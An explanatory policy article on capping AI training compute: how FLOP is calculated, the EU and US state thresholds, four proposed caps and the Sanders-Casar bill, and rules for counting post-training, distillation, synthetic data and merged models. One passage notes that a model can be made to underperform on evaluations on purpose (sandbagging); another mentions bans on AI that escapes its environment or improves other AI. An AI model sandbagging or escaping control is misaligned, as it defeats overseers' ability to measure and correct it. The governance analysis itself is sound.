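# Setting training-compute caps for AI near the level of present frontier models

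## What a training-compute cap limits and why it is written in FLOP

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Several proposals to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, rely on such a cap. Most set it between 10^25 and 10^27 arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train today's largest models. No country has enacted a cap. Laws in the European Union and three US states use training compute only to determine which developers must report on their models or test them.

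A training-compute cap is simple to state, but a fixed cap allows more capable models every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The main disagreement about caps is whether to lower the number as methods improve, and that argument depends on what the number measures.

### FLOP, parameters and tokens

Caps are written in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Policy writing often mixes up the two units. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on state AI laws, expands the FLOPs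 in those laws as operations "per second". With that reading, a threshold of 10^26 would describe a machine with a hundred billion NVIDIA H100 chips.

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model receives text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers begin with pre-training, a single enormous run on general data. They follow it with post-training, a set of later runs that shape the model's reasoning, behavior and performance on particular tasks.

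Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put it at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They wrote before developers began to train reasoning models with long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers.

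For pre-training, a short formula gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those go into the formula.

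For example, Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, lists the same figure, also estimated from parameter count and dataset size.

One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them run at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken the same cluster 110 days.

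The European Commission's guidance gives examples of calculating training compute from model size and training data, and from hardware use, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 370,000 H100-hours comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

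| Training compute | Time on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | Chip rental at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | $1.25 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | $12.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | $125 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | $1.25 billion |

Heim and Koessler used this rental price in 2024 and called it optimistic. Their own cost estimates are lower, at $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. To match those estimates at this rental price, chips would have to run at about 70% of peak. Staff and preliminary experiments are extra costs.

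### Why proposers cap compute and not capability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an example treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, would ideally limit AI capabilities directly. But according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows what a model can do until after it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

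A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies have good reason to do this anyway, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and needs a budget. EU law relies on this by requiring developers to notify the Commission when they expect to cross its threshold, even if they have not yet crossed it. According to PPC Land, the rule exists because developers allocate compute in advance.

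Compute is also harder to fake than a test result. Small changes in a prompt can change what a capability evaluation finds, and no evaluation can easily prove that an ability is absent. A company can even make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). But a developer who cuts training compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted.

Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because a company that rents out chips can record how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Evading the cap with a small cluster would be slow. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at peak speed would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they would need five years.

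A limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP doesn't affect hobbyists, most universities or most startups, because they can't afford training runs that large. As chips improve, it will affect more of them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a run of a given size gets cheaper even if training methods don't improve.

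These conveniences matter only because training compute is empirically linked to capability. As developers increase compute, together with data and model size, a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on real tasks.

### Where the proxy fails

Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

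A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities jump suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Heim and Koessler agree that the scoring produces them, but people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. For someone setting a cap, the jumps mean that tests on one model are weak evidence of what a model trained with several times the compute can do.

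How much risk a capability creates depends on the world outside the model: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to do harm, and how well institutions cope. These factors matter a lot for misuse but less for superintelligence, where the worry is about the capability itself. A cap designed for general-purpose models would also miss specialised models such as AI tools for biology, which generally take about 100 times less compute, according to Heim and Koessler.

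Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability, since it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such gains to stay incremental and thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Reasoning models have cast some doubt on that expectation. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its benchmark scores because such models may show a different relationship between compute and performance.

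The most important weakness of a fixed cap is algorithmic progress, meaning that better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability each year. Researchers express the accumulated gain as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since that date, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to match it. A cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP therefore permits more capable models as methods improve.

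Writing the cap in effective compute would lose most of the advantages of using compute, though it would seem to solve this problem. The figure depends on which test defines "the same capability", and nobody can measure it reliably before the model exists. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now.

They also argue that the cruder the proxy, the milder and more provisional the requirement attached to it should be. Compute is a crude proxy, so it should serve as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, and the results should determine what happens next. A cap is a flat ban, which is about as definitive as a requirement can be, so their case for thresholds does not by itself justify caps. They do accept that higher thresholds can carry stricter requirements, and that compute alone may be enough to decide where only a few well-resourced companies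 fall above the line.

MIRI lists much the same limits, citing Heim and Koessler among others, but still wants a ban. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Its treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which would make the relation between FLOP and capability more stable than it is now. Unlike the argument for a filter, the argument for a ban thus rests on the premise that it is too dangerous to train the model first and examine it afterwards.

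### Bans and regulatory thresholds in current law

A regulatory threshold is a FLOP level above which a developer must report, test or seek a licence, but may still train. A proposal can contain both a cap and a regulatory threshold. MIRI's proposal, for example, bans training runs above one level and requires developers to declare runs in a tier below it and submit them to monitoring. The compute figures now in EU and US law are all regulatory thresholds.

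Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify which models are general-purpose (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

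Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers can keep a model off the European market, but they do not limit the size of a training run.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP reflects the technology of 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although the Act lets the Commission change the number as algorithms and hardware improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still gave 10^25 as the EU threshold in July 2026.

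California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois's takes effect the same day.

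Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. The duties are mostly to disclose information. Developers above the threshold must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but California's bill sets no particular standards for doing so, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

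Congress has passed no comparable law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that a federal order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and that the administration presented a further order in September as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. It would allow the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop frontier models, of which training compute is one.

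## The caps that have been proposed

The proposed caps come from essays, research papers and draft treaties. Four proposals published since 2024 would make it illegal to train a model with more than a specified amount of compute, and the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the most permissive. The gap reflects disagreement about how much compute is dangerous, and some of it arises because the caps are meant to serve different purposes.

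### Early proposals without a number

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient.

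Yudkowsky proposed a cap with no exception for governments or militaries, but gave no figure for it. States would track every GPU sold and would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He considered an exemption only for AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet.

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. The member states would halt advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure institution, which they would support jointly and whose benefits they would share. Companies could still build narrow AI models. The three authors did not work out the legal rules for the moratorium.

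Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted such rules a month later in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. The parties would also prepare emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty.

### A Narrow Path

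Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, returned to the subject in October 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, written with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The first phase of their plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would explicitly prohibit superintelligence, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI that improves other AI. It would also set compute thresholds to limit how generally capable models become.

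Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the thresholds in *A Narrow Path* with those in three later plans. They list two bans in *A Narrow Path*, one on training with more than 10^27 FLOP and one on processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. A licensing tier below the bans starts at 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. Developers would also need a licence to modify an existing model in a way that makes it more capable, however little compute the change takes.

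The speed limit is by far the tighter of the two bans. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it equals the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A developer with a single cluster at the legal limit would therefore stay well below 10^27 FLOP for years, unless the rules let it combine several clusters in one run.

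The licensing tier begins with clusters of about 100 H100s, which would also need almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. So regulators would know about a cluster long before it could carry out a training run that needs a licence.

Like MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* proposes concentrating the most advanced work in a single international laboratory. It also calls for an international commission to set and revise the thresholds.

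### Keep the Future Human

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published his own plan in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its eighth chapter, "How to not build AGI", separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. Aguirre would prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence, and he wants the definitions for this category to be as crisp as possible so that inspectors can verify compliance. Powerful general-purpose systems already exist and involve many grey areas, so he would manage them through institutions, licences and liability.

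Aguirre's proposal includes two precise, hard limits. The total compute that goes into any AI output, including the training of the model behind it, may not exceed 10^27 FLOP. The rate at which a system computes its outputs may not exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre adds the second limit because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute for inference (running a finished model) as well as for training.

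According to Keep the Future Human, no AI system had used 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote it, and the right limit might turn out to be higher or lower as researchers learn more about how capability grows with compute. He calls both limits starting values, "adjustable as appropriate".

Developers would have to report the compute they use to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would submit well-documented estimates every quarter, and later they would attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. 10^18 FLOP/s is the speed of about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of NVIDIA's then-new B200 chips, worth around $5 million.

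Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how such a regime could come about. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and could lift the pause if they refused.

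Within about a year, US companies would have to register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware and its software. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would then need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. It would receive data on how the chips are running and could shut them off by withholding permission.

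The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would next negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would decide the compute limits in discussion with the member states, and the limits would then be legally binding in each state. It could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if that became safe. Aguirre suggests a safety standard as high as provable guarantees for raising it.

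For models below the cap, the rules in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human depend on three properties: how autonomously a model acts, how general it is and whether it matches human experts. Developers could train a model strong in one of these without any formality, but would have to register with a national authority for a model strong in two. Aguirre defines AGI as a model strong in all three. Its developer would need approval of a safety and security plan before training it, and a safety case to deploy it. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level.

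Developers of AGI would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Models trained with much less compute than the cap would be exempt. Aguirre sets the exemption limit at least ten times below the cap, at 10^26 FLOP or less.

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which he describes in *Keep the Future Human* as more centralised and more reliant on outright prohibition than his own plan. He expects *A Narrow Path* to need more political will.

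### Building the Pause Button

Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues published *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* in June 2025. The "pause button" is a system that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off their compute. The paper sets the ban at 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the level proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and his co-authors, and lists no licensing or monitoring tier below it.

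The legal effect of a 10^25 FLOP threshold varies widely. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to register it under Aguirre's plan and obtain a licence under *A Narrow Path*. In the EU it would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the run.

Most of their paper is about how to enforce the ban. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on the number of operations they can perform, and their firmware would require a licence that expires after a certain amount of use. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. Governments would restrict exports of AI chips and of the equipment used to make them, and would limit how many chips manufacturers produce. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, only this proposal and MIRI's agreement include limits on production.

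Neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre proposes measures for finding hidden data centres, according to the same comparison. *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's agreement both provide for satellite and aerial surveillance and monitoring of power consumption.

### The MIRI agreement

Aaron Scher and colleagues published MIRI's example treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. A technical body set up under the agreement could revise the thresholds.

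This cap would affect far more developers than the other three. Renting chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million, which many startups can afford. The monitored tier begins at about $12,500 worth of chip time, so university laboratories would have to declare some of their training runs.

MIRI proposes a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers already hold models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they could keep improving those models if the limit covered only new training runs. *A Narrow Path* addresses the same gap by requiring a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. Applying that requirement involves judging what a modification does, whereas MIRI's rule can be applied just by counting operations.

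The agreement also covers hardware that is not being used for training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility monitored by cameras, where inspectors would have access to the chips. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten found that, of the eight proposals they examined, only this one would gather all AI chips into monitored sites.

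Besides limiting training, the coalition would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

### The figures side by side

| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed banned above | Lower tier | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | No superintelligence for 20 years |
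| Keep the Future Human (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, for inference | Registration from 10^25 FLOP; reporting and remote permission from 10^18 FLOP/s | No runaway to superintelligence; AGI only under strict conditions |
| *Building the Pause Button* (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | No dangerously powerful models |
| MIRI agreement (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | None | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s | A halt to dangerous progress until it is safe to continue |

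The figures for *A Narrow Path*, *Building the Pause Button* and the MIRI agreement come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Their entry for Aguirre gives the right numbers but calls his lower tier a licensing regime. Aguirre himself says a developer would only have to register or report a run above 10^25 FLOP. "Licensing" better describes his rule for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s, which could not keep running without permission from the governor.

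Their comparison also puts both speed limits in one row, although Aguirre's applies to running a model. A company could comply with Aguirre's limit and still train on a cluster of any size, as long as the training run stayed below 10^27 FLOP. A run at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach that total in 116 days.

### A ban defined by capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their published summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the ban by what a system can do and gives no compute figure.

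A system counts as superintelligence under this definition if it meets either of two criteria. It meets the first if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could easily be modified to reach that level. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

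Despite its name, the bill would also ban systems that merely match humans, which most researchers would call AGI, not superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would forbid AGI outright, while Aguirre would let a developer train it if the authorities approved its safety plan.

Sanders and Casar would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and procedures for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements to extend the ban to other countries.

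The full bill goes further than the summary. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes a provision on "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers.

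The bill's sponsors say today's models can already do both. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories are developing now. This seems right if the sponsors describe the models correctly, because one trait is enough for the bill to ban a model. If so, the bill would also be stricter than MIRI's agreement in one respect. MIRI's agreement would stop new training runs but let people keep using current AI, while the bill's ban on possession would extend to models that companies trained years ago.

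An important advantage of a capability definition over a compute cap is that it does not loosen as algorithms improve, because a model with a banned ability is illegal however little compute went into it. The drawback, which led MIRI to settle for compute, is that a developer cannot know before a training run which abilities the model will have. The pause would avoid this problem for a time. Once it ended, the agency would need a way to decide which runs may start, and it might well use a compute threshold.

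Casar has since shown interest in a narrower measure, a short bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In November 2026, according to Reason, he called such a bill an important priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

### How the goals shape the numbers

A cap meant only to prevent superintelligence can be set above the compute used to train any existing model, if superintelligence would take much more. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP makes sense on that assumption. He does not expect it to prevent AGI, and in Keep the Future Human he writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He therefore relies heavily on liability and safety approvals, which would apply well below the cap.

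Preventing human-level general AI with a compute cap alone would require estimating how much training compute such a system needs, and that amount keeps changing as methods improve. Sanders and Casar avoid the estimate by naming the capability itself in the ban.

A cap can halt progress only if it is no higher than the compute used to train existing models. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP clearly meets this condition, since Meta used 38 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The 10^25 FLOP cap that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose also meets it, since Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that amount. They say they aim to prevent dangerously powerful systems, but their cap would stop developers from repeating training runs completed years ago.

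Someone who objects that 10^27 is too high may therefore disagree with Aguirre about what the cap is for, even if both expect the same capabilities from a given amount of compute. But different goals do not explain the whole gap between proposals, since Aguirre and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence and their caps still differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI sets its limit far below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute would be too much. Aguirre would start above the frontier and rely on an international agency to lower the limit if necessary.

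## Deciding what counts toward the cap

The rules for counting compute can matter as much as the size of the cap. A small model can fall under a cap of 10^25 FLOP or exceed it twentyfold, depending on whether its developer must include the compute used to train a larger model that helped to train it. No accounting standard settles such questions. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the lack of a standard makes compute use hard to audit. It contrasts this with financial accounting, where shared principles make it possible to compare companies.

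Several groups have nevertheless drafted rules for what to count. Aguirre's rules count the most compute. MIRI's appear in a version of its treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The EU's are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's rules are for a regulatory threshold rather than a ban, but a cap would raise the same questions. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower count in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

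### Aguirre's rules

Aguirre's rules, in an appendix to Keep the Future Human, start from what he calls the compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, the graph contains every earlier digital computation where a different result could have changed the output. A developer may leave a computation out only with a clear reason to believe that it had no influence. If some of the training data came from another AI model, the computations behind that model count too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material.

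He defines three quantities from this graph:

- Training Compute is all the compute behind a neural network, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the compute behind a single output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

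For a single network trained on human-written data, Training Compute is the total that developers usually report. For a fine-tuned model, it includes the compute used to train the base model, prepare the fine-tuning data, and do the fine-tuning. For a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger model, it includes the compute used to train both models. Trial models that a human judged and discarded do not count.

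Aguirre notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidelines that include less compute than his.

### Pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning

All the rules count pre-training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training compute and that post-training added little to the total. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again each time someone fine-tuned it.

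The second argument has weakened. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. If a cap excluded post-training, a developer could stop pre-training just below the cap and then use any amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

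Including reinforcement learning raises the further question of whether to count the compute a model uses to produce the attempts it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for three steps. For each token, generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, evaluating it with a reference copy of the model takes another 2, and updating the parameters takes the usual 6. A rule that counted only the updates would therefore cover 6 of every 10 operations.

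Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program learned by playing against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the result took about 10^11.

Erben and colleagues therefore count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search meets the second condition because its games were useful mainly for training that version of the program.

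### Fine-tuning an existing model

If fine-tuning did not count, a developer could take any finished model and keep training it past the cap. Aguirre prevents this by adding the new compute to what the model has already used. Under his cap of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could still put about another 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP into Llama 3.1 405B.

The same method would not work with MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, because Llama 3.1 405B is already far above that level and even a minor correction to it would be illegal. MIRI instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for each post-training run, however much compute went into the base model. Under the treaty's definitions, in *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer could not resume pre-training on an old model and claim the higher limit for new runs.

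MIRI's limit is strict for long training runs, but it would not stop improvements that need little compute. If the estimate by Erben and colleagues is right, Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used more than three times the limit. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average test score of its Tülu 405B model from 58.2 to 61.2 by tuning it on pairs of better and worse answers, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/200 of the limit.

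### Synthetic data

Developers often train models on text that other models generated. If the cap didn't count the compute used to generate that text, developers could shift compute from training to data generation.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public data. Aguirre would also count the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

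Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the count entirely. Otherwise, they argue, a company that generates its own data would have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher generates or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. This can let the student reach a given level of capability with less compute than if it trained on ordinary data.

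Suppose a student model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its teacher model took 2 × 10^26, and the cap is 10^25. If only the student's training counts, the run uses half the allowance and is legal. If the teacher's counts as well, the total is 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times the cap.

A middle option is to count the work the teacher does for the student but not the teacher's own training. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026), a study of small language models, uses this formula for a teacher that scores every token in the student's training data:

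compute = 6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

The formula's term for text that the student generates itself is zero here. The teacher's share is one third of the student's training compute times the ratio of the teacher's size to the student's. In the example, the student's training run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP under the cap, so it stays legal only if the teacher is at most three times the student's size. A teacher ten times as large would add 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

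| What counts | Total | Result under a cap of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Legal |
| Student's training and the scoring by a teacher ten times its size | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Illegal |
| Student's and teacher's training | 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP | Illegal |

If the same teacher scored only a tenth of the tokens, the middle option would give 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the run would be legal again.

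The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Erben and colleagues also exclude it, but they count the compute the teacher uses for scoring. MIRI's definitions do not mention teachers.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute matters most when a cap first takes effect. Nobody could legally train a new teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^25, but teachers trained with that much compute may already exist. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 conference paper, finds that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if a teacher is already available. It generally does not if the developer must first train a teacher for a single student. So distilling models that companies trained before the cap would be the least compute-intensive way around it.

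Aguirre's rule closes that route but is hard to apply. The developer of the student may not know how much compute went into a teacher owned by another company. The web also contains a lot of text written by AI models, and on a strict reading of the causal graph, the compute behind those models would count toward the total for any model trained on that text. The rule also treats a student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers the same as one trained on a billion. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out how much of a teacher's compute a student's abilities reflect.

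One compromise would be to count the teacher model's training compute only if the developer deliberately trained on the teacher's outputs. This would spare developers who merely use web text, but inspectors would need access to training data as well as chip records.

### Discarded trial runs

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to test ideas. Aguirre, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all leave these experiments out of the final model's total. This lets a company train ten models just below the cap and release the best one. The company can also use unlimited compute to find better methods, as long as each experiment stays below the cap.

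If experiments counted toward the cap, it would be unclear which model's total should include their compute, since knowledge from one experiment can benefit every later model.

The exclusions depend on human involvement. Aguirre excludes trials that someone discards "on the basis of human judgment", and the Commission excludes research that improves a model only through what humans learn from the research. If an AI agent ran the experiments and chose the best one, neither exclusion would clearly apply. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best training settings if they update a model's parameters, whether a human or an AI chooses the settings.

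### Merged models

Developers can merge several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. If only the compute used for merging counted, a developer could train many models just below the cap and then merge them using almost no extra compute.

When developers combine models, the Commission adds up the training compute of all the models whose parameters go into the result. Erben and colleagues also add it up when developers average models, but they count any shared base model only once. When separately trained models become parts of a larger one, each handling some of the input, they would count only the largest component, because combining models this way does not necessarily create new abilities.

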